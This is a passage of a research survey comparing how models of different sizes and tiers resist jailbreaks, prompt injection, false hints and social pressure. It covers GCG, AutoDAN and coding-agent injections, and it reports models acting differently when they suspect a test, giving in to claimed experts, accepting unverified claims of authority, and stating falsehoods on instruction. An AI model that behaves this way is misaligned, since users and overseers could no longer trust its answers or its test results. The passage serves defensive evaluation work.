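In all four families, the larger model had the smaller average drop. The drop is measured relative to the starting score, which gives some advantage to models that start higher. A fall from 80% to 75% counts as 6.25%, while a fall from 60% to 55% counts as 8.33%. But the smaller models also tended to lose more percentage points, so the result is not an artifact of the measure.

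A model could pass this test by ignoring everything in the prompt except the question, so Samsami and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they gave the models true hints. Every model scored close to 100%, so the larger models were reading the hints. In the second, they told the models to choose a wrong answer on purpose. The larger model in each family generally obeyed better, except in Gemma. The evidence that larger models can tell a false hint from a legitimate instruction is therefore weaker for Gemma than for the other three families.

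Samsami and colleagues also considered whether the larger models had memorised the test questions. When they removed the questions and left only the answer options, nearly all the models still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. So did a model whose training data did not include the test, which shows that the correct answer can be inferred from the options alone. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the larger models' resistance, but does not rule it out.

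Relying on stored knowledge can also be a weakness. In another winning task from the inverse scaling contest, prompts redefined a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and models had to give its first digit. Larger models more often gave the first digit of the usual π. The same tendency would help a model reject a false hint but hurt it when a user legitimately changes a definition.

### Adding the same safety training at every size

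Howe and colleagues (2025) came closest to the design that crosses size with training. They used ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned most of these models into classifiers, which choose between two labels, such as spam and not spam. Even the smallest Pythia model classified spam correctly at least 98% of the time, and the largest did so at least 99% of the time, so a difference between them under attack is unlikely to reflect a difference in basic ability. The researchers also attacked only items that the model had already classified correctly.

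The attacks added a short string to the text rather than trying to persuade the model. One tried random strings, while a stronger one called GCG used the model's internal calculations to find changes that would push it towards the wrong label.

Before safety training, size had no reliable effect. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one about 50 times smaller. When the task was to identify the longer of two words, size made no clear difference. Results for the Qwen models were also mixed.

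Howe and colleagues tested Qwen's chat models on harmful requests and found that resistance to attack rose steadily with size. They attacked each model only on the requests it had refused without an attack. The smallest model had refused 56% of all the requests, presumably those it was surest about, while the largest had refused 98%. This selection should have favoured the smallest model, which makes the larger models' advantage more convincing. The researchers attribute this advantage to Qwen's own safety training, from which larger models may learn more, but they did not vary that training, so this remains a hypothesis.

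They did vary the training of the classifiers. In each round, they attacked the current version of a model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary text. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. After further rounds, it was below 5% for models of every size. Training therefore had a larger and far more consistent effect than size.

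Larger models needed fewer training rounds than smaller ones to reach a given level of resistance, but more computation. After the same number of rounds, large and small models had improved by the same proportion, and a large model that started ahead kept its lead but did not widen it. Larger models may therefore have needed fewer rounds partly because they started ahead.

Size helped more clearly when the attack changed slightly. Howe and colleagues trained the models on attack strings at the end of the text, then moved the string to 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string moved to the very beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size. When the researchers trained models on random strings and then attacked them with GCG, small models benefited more than large ones.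 The attack success rate on small models fell from above 95% to below 75%.

### The balance between attacker and defender

Howe and colleagues also measured how much computation each side needs. For a model of a given size, the results roughly follow a power law:

attack computation needed ∝ (safety-training computation)ˢ

The attack computation here is the amount needed to succeed on 2% of texts. The exponent s was below 1 at every size. If it were 0.5, for example, and a developer doubled the training, the attacker would need only 2⁰·⁵ ≈ 1.4 times as much computation. An attacker who also doubled their computation would succeed on more than 2% of texts.

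The lines for larger models were more favourable to the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a very large model could eventually take more compute than defending it. That is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. It also depends on attacks that run the target model many times, with each run taking more compute as the model grows. A visitor who writes a persuasive message to the shop's assistant uses almost no compute, whatever the model's size.

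Comparisons across model sizes also depend on how researchers limit the attack. Larger Pythia models withstood more attack steps than smaller ones, but Qwen models of different sizes withstood similar numbers. In both families, larger models always took more computation to attack, because each step runs the model and larger models take more computation to run. If researchers use the same amount of computation against every model, the larger ones face fewer steps and look more resistant for that reason alone. Researchers can avoid this by using the same number of steps for every model.

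### Readable attacks on small models

Elaborate attacks written in ordinary language can show the opposite trend, succeeding more often against larger models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* tested 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters from 15 families, using 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, including asking directly. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 if attack success always rises with model size and −1 if it always falls. The correlation for average attack success was +0.11, which is indistinguishable from no relation. But it was +0.44 for AutoDAN, which rewrites hand-made jailbreak texts, and +0.50 for SimpleAdaptive, which combines an elaborate text with a computed ending. Both methods use the target model's output probabilities to tailor the prompt to it. The researchers think that larger models understood these texts better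 and therefore complied more often.

These correlations combine all the families, so they could partly reflect differences between developers, a problem that regression with family effects tries to solve. Comparing a smaller and a larger model within a family avoids mixing developers. The study's figures for five families, including two larger models that it tested for comparison, are:

| Family (parameters) | Plain request | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive |
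|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (135M → 1.7B) | 47% → 44% | 0% → 61% | 20% → 39% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B → 3B) | 21% → 27% | 30% → 10% | 47% → 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5B → 3B) | 13% → 14% | 59% → 73% | 44% → 80% |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B → 14B) | 36% → 20% | 49% → 10% | 41% → 96% |
| StableLM 2 (1.6B → 12B) | 76% → 19% | 66% → 86% | 80% → 94% |

SimpleAdaptive succeeded more often against the larger model in all five families, so differences between developers can't explain the whole correlation. The trend did not hold between two sizes of H2O-Danube3, where SimpleAdaptive's success rate fell from 36% to 30%. AutoDAN succeeded less often against the larger model in two of the five families, so larger models are not always more vulnerable to readable attacks.

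The larger Qwen 3 model refused plain harmful questions more often than the smaller one, but SimpleAdaptive raised the larger model's answer rate by 76 percentage points and the smaller model's by only 6. The two StableLM 2 models show almost the same contrast, although the smaller one already answered 76% of plain requests, so its rate could rise by at most 24 points.

Other properties also correlated differently with different attacks. Models trained on more text answered fewer plain harmful requests (a correlation of −0.49) but resisted SimpleAdaptive no better (+0.15). Models with higher scores on the knowledge exam MMLU also answered fewer plain harmful requests (−0.71), but SimpleAdaptive succeeded more often against them (+0.55). So did Crescendo (+0.54), which starts with harmless conversation and works towards the harmful request. The researchers call this analysis largely observational,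 since developers who use more text may also differ in their safety training.

They then gave three of the most vulnerable models extra training against SimpleAdaptive. The average attack success rate fell from 58% to 10%, and SimpleAdaptive stopped working altogether. But two methods that use a language model to write or rewrite the request still succeeded about 20% of the time, and Crescendo worked almost as well as before. Only two of the three models came from the same family, which is too few to tell whether the benefit grows with size.

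### The DeepSeek comparison

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, tested five sizes of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models and concluded that larger ones were more vulnerable. Their clearest example was GCG, the attack with computed strings. They also tested H-CoT, which puts text resembling a model's own reasoning into the prompt:

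| Parameters | Plain request | GCG | GCG minus plain (points) | H-CoT | H-CoT minus plain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 34.4% | 33.4% | −0.9 | 35.5% | 1.1 |
| 7B | 40.9% | 43.1% | 2.2 | 43.7% | 2.7 |
| 8B | 41.6% | 44.7% | 3.1 | 43.8% | 2.3 |
| 14B | 41.6% | 35.9% | −5.7 | 46.0% | 4.4 |
| 32B | 40.0% | 55.3% | 15.3 | 51.7% | 11.7 |

GCG's success rate rose by 22 points from the smallest model to the largest, but compliance with plain requests also rose by 6 points. GCG added little or nothing at the four smallest sizes, and the trend depends mostly on the 32-billion-parameter model. With about 400 text requests, differences below roughly 7 points could be chance, but the 15-point effect on the largest model is too big to be chance.

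Most other attacks showed weaker trends. The success rate of PAIR, in which another language model keeps revising the request, rose from 27.8% to 36.7%. A set of persuasive rewrites succeeded between 16% and 21% of the time, less often than the plain requests at every size. Some of the data look unreliable. The five figures for an attack called TAP are identical to those for a different attack in another table, probably because of a copying error.

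Comparing these models also can't isolate the effect of size, because they started from models with different training. DeepSeek made them by training existing models on its larger model's output. The 8-billion-parameter one started from Llama and the others from Qwen, and the two smallest Qwen models were versions specialised in mathematics.

### Text inserted into a model's reasoning

The effect of size can reverse depending on where the manipulative text appears. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they reply. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted text into this thinking as if the model had written it. They tested DeepSeek's distilled models from 7 to 70 billion parameters and three sizes each from the s1.1 and EXAONE Deep families.

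In one experiment, the inserted text was the first tenth of some reasoning about an unrelated problem. DeepSeek's larger models were better at recognising such text as irrelevant when asked, but worse at getting back to the right problem when the text appeared in their own thinking. The smallest model's accuracy on this second task was 1.3 times the largest's. The other two families showed a similar pattern, which suggests that recognising a distraction and recovering from it are separate skills. The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures and found that in 28 it had carried on in the style of the inserted text.

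Yang and colleagues tested models on 200 harmful requests with ten jailbreak prompts. In one version, the user asked a harmless question and the researchers inserted the harmful request and the jailbreak prompt into the model's thinking. The smallest model in each family resisted best. When nearly the same text was in the user's message instead, DeepSeek's larger models resisted better than its smaller ones.

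This reversal reflects more than where the text appeared, because the two versions also had different criteria for passing. When the harmful request was in the model's thinking, the model could pass by refusing it or by returning to the user's harmless question, which the smallest models did most often. When the harmful request came from the user, there was no harmless question, so the model could pass only by refusing. A fairer comparison would put a harmless question in both versions and report refusals separately. Still, the H-CoT results point the same way, since text that resembled reasoning had its largest effect on the largest DeepSeek model.

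### How developers' own training changes the effect of size

The most informative comparison from 2026 covers models that differ in both size and the training their developers gave them. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* tested 56 open-weight models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. It mainly compared base models, which have had no post-training, with instruction-tuned versions of the same size. Each question offered a true and a false answer, and the analysis kept only questions that the model answered correctly without pressure.

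A model can give in because it was barely confident of the truth or because the pressure moved it a long way. To separate these, the researchers measured how strongly a model prefers the true answer:

S = ln P(true answer) − ln P(false answer)

S₀ is this preference without pressure, and S₁ is the preference with it. The model changes its answer when S₁ falls below zero, which happens when the shift caused by the pressure, S₀ − S₁, is larger than S₀. For example, if pressure lowers a small model's preference by 2 from a starting value of 1, and a large model's by 3 from a starting value of 4, only the small model changes its answer, even though the large model's preference shifted more.

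The pressure had much effect only when it supported a particular wrong answer. Support from a claimed expert changed 55% of answers, and support from a claimed majority changed 21%. Controls in which the user only stated a role, such as professor or child, or mentioned a reward without saying what it was for, changed fewer than 1%.

Larger models were generally harder to sway. Instruction tuning often made small models easier to sway and usually made large ones harder. Larger base models favored the truth more strongly than smaller ones, but pressure shifted them slightly more. Among instruction-tuned models, this tendency to favor the truth grew faster with size than among base models, and pressure shifted the larger ones less.

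This is good evidence that size and training interact. It doesn't show that identical training helps large models more, because each developer chose its own methods and may have used different ones for different sizes. To test that, a researcher would need to apply the same training recipe to all the base models.

### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement could come from what a model needs to resist. When a user insists on a falsehood, knowing the truth helps, and larger models generally know more. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models more often kept a correct answer when the user stated a wrong opinion, but they were not consistently better at correcting their own mistakes when the question came with an opinion. In *SyPS* (2026), which measures how much social cues change a model's answers, the largest model, the 70-billion-parameter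 Llama 3.3, was the least sensitive. But models of 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely, so knowledge that comes with size can't be the only factor.

Factual knowledge helps much less against an injected instruction. Larger models are better at recognizing the attack but also better at following instructions, and which effect is stronger could depend on the task and on post-training. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* found that larger models were mostly easier to hijack. It also describes an inconsistency in an earlier study that reached the same conclusion, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model resisted better than the 8-billion one in a simulated web search. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found that small models followed instructions in web pages 4.2% of the time, medium ones 0.6% and large ones 1.2%. Some of its low rates for particular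 page formats occurred only because models failed to produce a usable answer.

Two experiments from 2026 found no advantage for large models. *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) put false instructions into notices that warn pilots of hazards. The attacks succeeded between 53% and 64% of the time against each of seven open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. The rates for OpenAI's two open models were 57.1% at 20 billion parameters and 56.7% at 120 billion. But each of the two faced about 145 attempts, so the data are compatible with a true difference of 10 percentage points in either direction. The experiment also had no matched control.

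*RIPA* (2026) tested prompt injections on models that control robots. An explicit command to override the instructions never worked on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and always worked on the 70-billion Llama 3.3. Both models always obeyed two other injections that imitated the structure of the prompt. The two Llamas come from different releases, so their training may explain the difference on the first attack. *RIPA* therefore concludes only that size alone does not guarantee resistance.

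Resistance also depends on the attacker. A larger model may resist a fixed hint or a weak attacker but fail against an attack tailored to it, as the capability-gap model in the previous section would predict. This could be why the larger Qwen 3 model was better at refusing plain requests but much worse at resisting SimpleAdaptive.

With harmful requests, the most vulnerable model in a family may be a mid-sized one. *JailBound* (2026) found this in all three series it compared by size. Attacks succeeded most often against the 14-billion-parameter model in Qwen 2.5, the 9-billion one in Qwen 3.5 and the 12-billion one in Gemma. Perhaps the smallest models misunderstand the attacks and the largest have learned more from safety training, but *JailBound* did not test this explanation. A comparison of only two sizes from such a family could show resistance rising or falling with size, depending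 on which two the researcher picked.

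## Comparing the small, middle and large models of one company

A shop that wants a commercial model often picks a company first and then chooses between its small, middle and large models. It can't download these models, retrain them or look up their sizes, so it can't use most of the controls that open-weight families allow.

Comparing models from one company removes some of the differences that would affect a comparison between companies. The company decides what all its models should refuse and whose instructions take priority, and customers usually reach every model through the same interface. But the company can vary almost everything else, and it often publishes little about what it varied.

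### What differs besides size

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a tier above Opus. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the release, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore don't know whether Fable is larger than Opus, or by how much.

A tier's name is also an unreliable guide to capability. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, although Fable is nominally the higher tier and Fable 5.1 had come out only three weeks earlier. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about capability therefore have to measure it for each model.

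The tiers also differ in age. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, Opus 5 on July 24 and Fable 5.1 on September 1. The later models may have been trained against newer attacks, so age can account for a difference in resistance between tiers.

Many models can reason before they answer, and customers can often choose how much. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 has five reasoning levels. Customers can't switch reasoning off in Fable 5.1. Anyone who tests each model at its default setting may be comparing models that use different amounts of reasoning.

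A company's own chat app usually adds a system prompt, standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its app's system prompt improved how Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests. A test through the app therefore measures the model and those instructions together.

Safeguards can differ even when the model is the same. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted customers. The safeguards also affect measured capability. According to TechSpot, the model scored 55.8% as Fable and 60.9% as Mythos on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work.

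Companies can change a model's safeguards without changing its name. After launch, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests, according to its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, described a safeguard that made Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop competing AI models, without the user being told. According to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours, and users now see when a classifier has moved them to another model.

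Tiers may also differ in how often they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects figures from Anthropic's audits of model behaviour for the share of conversations in which a model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a decision. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If models are more careful when they suspect a test, recognising tests more often could make newer or more capable models look more resistant than they are in ordinary use. cheema objects that Anthropic has not estimated how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

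### Checks to run before testing

The researcher first has to decide whether to compare models or products. A shop owner wants to know how often an attack on the product succeeds, whichever model happens to answer. A researcher asking about capability needs to know which model resisted. The same test can serve both purposes if the researcher takes some precautions:

- Use the programming interface instead of the chat app, and give every tier the same shop instructions.
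- Request an exact model version where the company offers one, and record the date of every attempt.
- Set the reasoning level explicitly, then check in the returned data that the model reasoned when it should have and didn't when it shouldn't.
- Log which model answered each request, and whether a safeguard blocked it, changed it or passed it to another model.
- Send the control prompts first and count how many of them the safeguards divert.
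- Alternate between tiers throughout the test, so that an update halfway through doesn't affect only the tier that comes last.
- Repeat a small set of reference prompts at the start, middle and end, because a hidden update may show up only as a change in the answers.

Researchers should log which model answered at every step of a longer task, since a safeguard may intervene partway through. If the interface doesn't identify the model, they can report a result for the product but not for the model behind it.

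### When another model answers

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows how much this log can matter. The older version of Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With reasoning on, and without Anthropic's extra protection against prompt injection, the results were:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Requests that Opus 4.8 answered instead |
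|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | None |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 57% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 99% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 95% |

The 9.26% is mostly a measurement of Opus 4.8, an older model, because a classifier that looks for cybersecurity misuse passed it most of the requests sent to the two Fable models. Anthropic calls this a fallback. The success rates alone therefore can't establish that the more capable tiers were easier to manipulate, even though Sonnet, the tier below Opus, had a lower rate.

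A coding attack seems to trigger the fallback far more often than ordinary work does. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An injection that tells a coding agent to steal passwords or delete files looks much like the misuse that the classifier is meant to catch. A fake product review that asks for a discount code probably looks less like it, so Fable itself would usually answer in the shop's assistant. The coding result would then be a poor predictor of how the shop's assistant behaves, even though it accurately describes the product under that attack.

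*Behold Mythos!* reports that customers can also set Fable 5 to refuse a request flagged by the classifier instead of passing it to Opus 4.8. In the coding test, refusing would have prevented nearly all the successful attacks but left nearly all the agent's tasks unfinished. If testers logged only whether attacks succeeded, this setting would appear highly resistant to manipulation.

Fable 5's attack success rate in coding rose sharply between two system cards. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the June card, gives rates of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, also with 200 attempts per scenario. The September card gives 9.70% for Fable 5. The fallback can explain only part of that rise, because replacing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 should have produced a rate of about 2%. The classifier diverted 99% of attacks, so the rest of the rise can't be explained by it diverting only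 the most effective ones. Something else in the test must have changed as well, perhaps the attacker, the scenarios or the reasoning setting.

### Why the 369 direct answers are not a random sample

Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 of the requests in the coding test, and no attack succeeded in any of them. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered in its place. Fable 5.1 therefore looks far more resistant than Opus 4.8. If the 369 requests were a random sample, zero successes would put the true attack success rate for Fable 5.1 below about 0.8% with 95% confidence.

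But the classifier selected those requests by their content. It may have let through attacks that were vague, badly written or aimed at something fairly harmless, which almost any model would have resisted. Or it may have let through the best disguised attacks, which would make zero successes more impressive than it looks. The requests may also come from only a few scenarios. Each scenario had 200 attempts, so as few as two could have supplied all 369.

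A short calculation shows how little the direct answers establish by themselves. Let u be the unknown rate at which Fable 5.1 would have given way to the diverted requests. Its rate over all the requests would then be:

0.05 × 0% + 0.95 × u = 0.95u

Nobody observed u, so without further assumptions the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. A rate near 95% is very unlikely for a model that resists injection well elsewhere, but other tests are needed to rule it out.

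The Opus 5 results suggest that Opus 4.8's rate depended heavily on which requests the classifier sent it. The classifier also passed 57% of Opus 5's requests to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had given way to 9.77% of these, as it did with the requests diverted from Fable 5.1, the overall rate for Opus 5 would have been at least 5.6%. The actual rate was 2.68%, so Opus 4.8 gave way to at most about 4.7% of the requests diverted from Opus 5, less than half its rate on those from Fable 5.1.

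This also complicates Anthropic's explanation that the fallback accounts for almost all of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the lower tiers. The fallback clearly accounts for Fable 5.1's high rate, but the shares of diverted requests, 95% and 57%, aren't enough to produce the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 unless the diverted requests also differed.

The best test would be to run both models on all the attacks with the classifiers off. Anthropic could do this, but outside testers can't, because the company now requires them to keep its blocking classifiers on. Outside testers could still log the attacks that Fable 5.1 answered directly and send them to Opus 4.8. If 36 of the 369 attacks (about 10%) succeeded against Opus 4.8, the fact that none succeeded against Fable 5.1 would be strong evidence that it resists better. If Opus 4.8 also resisted them all, Fable 5.1's result would show only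 that the attacks were weak.

### How the order changes with the test

Anthropic also reports results from the newer, stronger version of Shade and from two further tests, in which agents controlled a computer's graphical interface or used a web browser. None of these results include the extra protection against injection:

| Test | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, newer Shade | 19.47% | 90.93% | 86.87% | 56.87% |
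| Computer use | 2.25% | 0.18% | 2.50% | 0.07% |
| Browser | 0.28% | 2.09% | 6.04% | 2.64% |

Against the newer Shade, Opus 5 fell from second best of the four products to worst. The fallback was again important to Fable 5.1's result, because the classifier passed about 64% of its requests to Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so attacks must have succeeded on roughly 89% of the requests passed to Opus 4.8 to produce Fable 5.1's overall attack success rate of 56.87%.

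These 2,826 answers are better evidence than the 369 because there are many more of them and they came from a far more effective attacker, though the classifier selected them as well. Some attacks also succeeded against Fable 5 and Opus 5 directly, so an attack that gets past a classifier can still do harm. Fable 5.1 probably resisted these attacks better than its predecessor, but how much better is uncertain because Anthropic's classifiers are not equally sensitive on every product. Anthropic adjusted Fable 5.1's classifiers to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than Opus 5's.

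The order changed again when Anthropic added probes, safeguards that inspect the material an agent has fetched before the agent acts on it. The probes reduced the newer Shade's success rate to 12.80% for Fable 5.1, 15.76% for Sonnet 5, 18.21% for Opus 5 and 34.09% for Fable 5. Sonnet 5 had been the most resistant by a wide margin, but the probes stopped only about a fifth of the successful attacks on it, compared with four-fifths of those on Opus 5. A shop choosing the most resistant model would therefore pick Fable 5.1 if it used the probes and Sonnet 5 if it didn't.

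The computer-use test is less affected by the fallback, which handled only 10% of Fable 5.1's requests. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 resisted attacks better than Sonnet 5 in this test, but it had only 14 scenarios. Attacks succeeded at least once in four scenarios against Sonnet 5, one against Opus 5 and two against Fable 5.1, and chance could easily produce such a difference. Most of the successful attacks behind Sonnet 5's 2.25% may come from one or two scenarios in which the attacker found an attack that worked repeatedly.

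In the browser test, which had 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, Sonnet 5 was the most resistant. Fable 5.1 gave way in 29 attempts, but 20 of these were the work of Opus 4.8 and one was the work of Opus 5, which takes over when a biology classifier intervenes. Dividing the successes by the number of attempts that involved each model gives approximate rates:

| Model that answered for Fable 5.1 | Share of attempts | Successful attacks | Approximate rate |
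|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 itself | 84% | 8 | 0.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 11% | 20 | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 5% | 1 | 2% |

Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 disappears when we count only the attempts that Fable 5.1 handled. The test also put Opus 4.8 at a disadvantage, because Anthropic developed the attacks on its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.7. The eight attempts that still succeeded show that Fable 5.1 isn't immune to injection, though the coding results might suggest it is.

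Auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, reduced the attack success rate to zero for three of the products. One attack succeeded against Fable 5, after a fallback to Opus 4.8. With all the safeguards on, the browser test no longer distinguishes between model tiers.

Results for one kind of task often don't predict results for another, so averaging them can hide large differences. VentureBeat reported that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, resisted every attack in a coding test, but that when it controlled a graphical interface, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one attempt in 200 succeeded in 78.6% of cases.

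### The external benchmark and release dates

On Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks that transfer between models, Fable 5.1 did best. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against it, 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. The fallback made little difference to Fable 5.1's result. One attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that the fallback diverted (about 0.06%), and four succeeded in the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself (about 0.07%).

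On the same benchmark, Fable 5's fallback model, Opus 4.8, gave way in 1.13% of its runs, slightly less than the 1.43% for the runs Fable 5 handled itself. Yet on the benchmark's July version, an attacker given 15 tries succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.8% against Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If Opus 4.8 is the weaker model, it should have done worse on a random sample of the same attacks. The most likely reason it gave way less often is that the attacks diverted to it were easier to resist. This is further evidence that direct answers and fallback answers aren't comparable.

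The models' ranking on this benchmark follows release date more closely than tier. In the July results, the oldest model, Opus 4.8, was the least resistant, and Fable 5 came next. The newest, Opus 5, was the most resistant at 2.0%, although it belongs to a lower tier than Fable 5. In September, the ranking from least to most resistant was Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, again the order of release.

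Capability rose over those months too, so the pattern doesn't prove that age matters more. But Opus 5 resisted better than Fable 5 even though, by Anthropic's own assessment, it is no more capable overall. The simplest explanation is better training against injection. In an older comparison, a larger model also resisted less well than a smaller one. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results, reports that single attacks on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded about 14% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 18% against the larger Opus 4.6, but only 0.1% against Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model than either.

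### An error in the reasoning setting

Anthropic's September card also corrects a mistake in its earlier ones. Gray Swan had labelled some runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking", Anthropic's term for answering without reasoning first, but the models had been reasoning. The test program left the thinking setting blank, which had come to mean that the newest models decide how much to reason. The earlier results had therefore compared two versions of reasoning, with one mislabelled as no reasoning.

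The corrected results show why this matters for a comparison of tiers. In the computer-use test, attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.18% | 3.57% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4.86% |

Opus 5 resists manipulative prompts better than Sonnet 5 when both use the same reasoning setting, but Sonnet 5 with reasoning resists them better than Opus 5 without it. If a run is mislabelled, the effect of reasoning could therefore look like a difference between model tiers.

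Reasoning doesn't always help a model resist attacks. Against the newer Shade in coding, it halved the attack success rate for Sonnet 5, from 40.30% to 19.47%, but the rate for Opus 5 was higher with reasoning (90.93%) than without it (84.94%). The fallback may have affected the Opus 5 figures. A researcher should compare the tiers at each setting they share and report the results separately, because an average could hide opposite effects.

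### Refusal, false authority and pressure to lie

A model that resists instructions hidden in a document may still comply with a malicious user. Anthropic tested some of its models on openly harmful requests without the extra safeguards, so no fallback affected the results:

| Requests | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests refused | 90.7% | 83.6% | 90.3% |
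| Legitimate coding requests completed | 96.9% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Malicious computer-use tasks refused | 84.68% | 93.75% | 85.71% |

Opus 5, the middle tier, refused the fewest malicious requests in coding and the most in computer use, so refusals did not rise or fall steadily with tier. It also completed the most legitimate coding requests, which suggests that it was more willing to help with security work overall. The coding test used 61 malicious prompts with ten runs of each, so a difference on five prompts could account for Opus 5's gap of about seven points. The computer-use figures average runs with and without reasoning for Sonnet and Opus but include only runs with reasoning for Mythos, a difference that a table of tiers can hide.

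These were plain requests, so they correspond to control prompts and don't measure a manipulation effect. Injection results can't replace results on such requests, because Opus 5.5 resisted injection at least as well as Opus 5 in every test that Anthropic reported, but refused malicious requests to agents at the lowest rate of the models in the comparison.

In its audit of simulated conversations, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, from its most capable tier, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The shop's visitor exploits this weakness when he claims to be the developer. Mythos 5.1 was also more likely than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when instructed to by a system prompt, if the falsehood seemed fairly harmless. These findings don't show that greater capability caused either problem, but they are evidence against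 the idea that it reliably prevents them.

### Larger tiers that resist better

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are the clearest recent example of resistance increasing with model tier. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Opus 5 reports their results on Gray Swan's benchmark. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, the largest tier, 30.4% against Terra, the middle one, and 43.9% against Luna, the smallest. All three are from the same generation, so release date is less likely to explain the differences than it is for the Claude models.

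The gap between Sol and Luna is large, but the differences between neighbouring tiers are less certain. The July version of the benchmark had 28 scenarios. If each counts equally, one scenario in which the attack always works on one model and never on the other shifts the difference between them by 3.6 points. Three such scenarios would account for the 10.4 points between Sol and Terra.

It's also unclear how much of the pattern comes from the models themselves. Anthropic believes Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may include additional safeguards. OpenAI might protect Sol more heavily than Luna, or might have given it more safety training. The test also uses a fixed set of attacks that transfer well between models, so the results don't show that Sol would better resist an attack adapted to it. A shop that expects ordinary attacks still has a good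 reason to prefer Sol over Luna.

Haiku, Anthropic's smallest tier, was also the least resistant in the public contest with human attackers. In the persuasion experiments, GPT-4o mini was likewise easier to persuade than GPT-4o.

### Smaller tiers that refuse more poems

The 2025 study of adversarial poetry found the opposite order within the GPT-5 and Claude families, where the small models refused more often than the large ones. The study tested 25 models with harmful requests written as poems, each sent in a single message. In the main set of 20 hand-written poems, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 10% and GPT-5-Nano to none.

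That difference is two poems out of 20, which could easily be chance. Seeing the same direction in more than one model family makes the pattern more credible, but agreement across families from different companies isn't enough to establish a general rule.

The researchers suggest that small models may not understand the metaphors well enough to find the request inside the poem, or may be quicker to refuse anything unusual. They also suggest that large models may have read so much literature that they respond to a poem as literature and overlook the danger of the request. The researchers did not test any of these explanations.

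Harmless requests written as poems in the same style would help separate these explanations. If GPT-5-Nano can't restate them in plain prose, or refuses them too, its refusals of harmful poems are weak evidence of resistance. If it understands and answers the harmless poems but still refuses the harmful ones more often than the large model does, it resists this kind of framing better.

### A newer version that did worse

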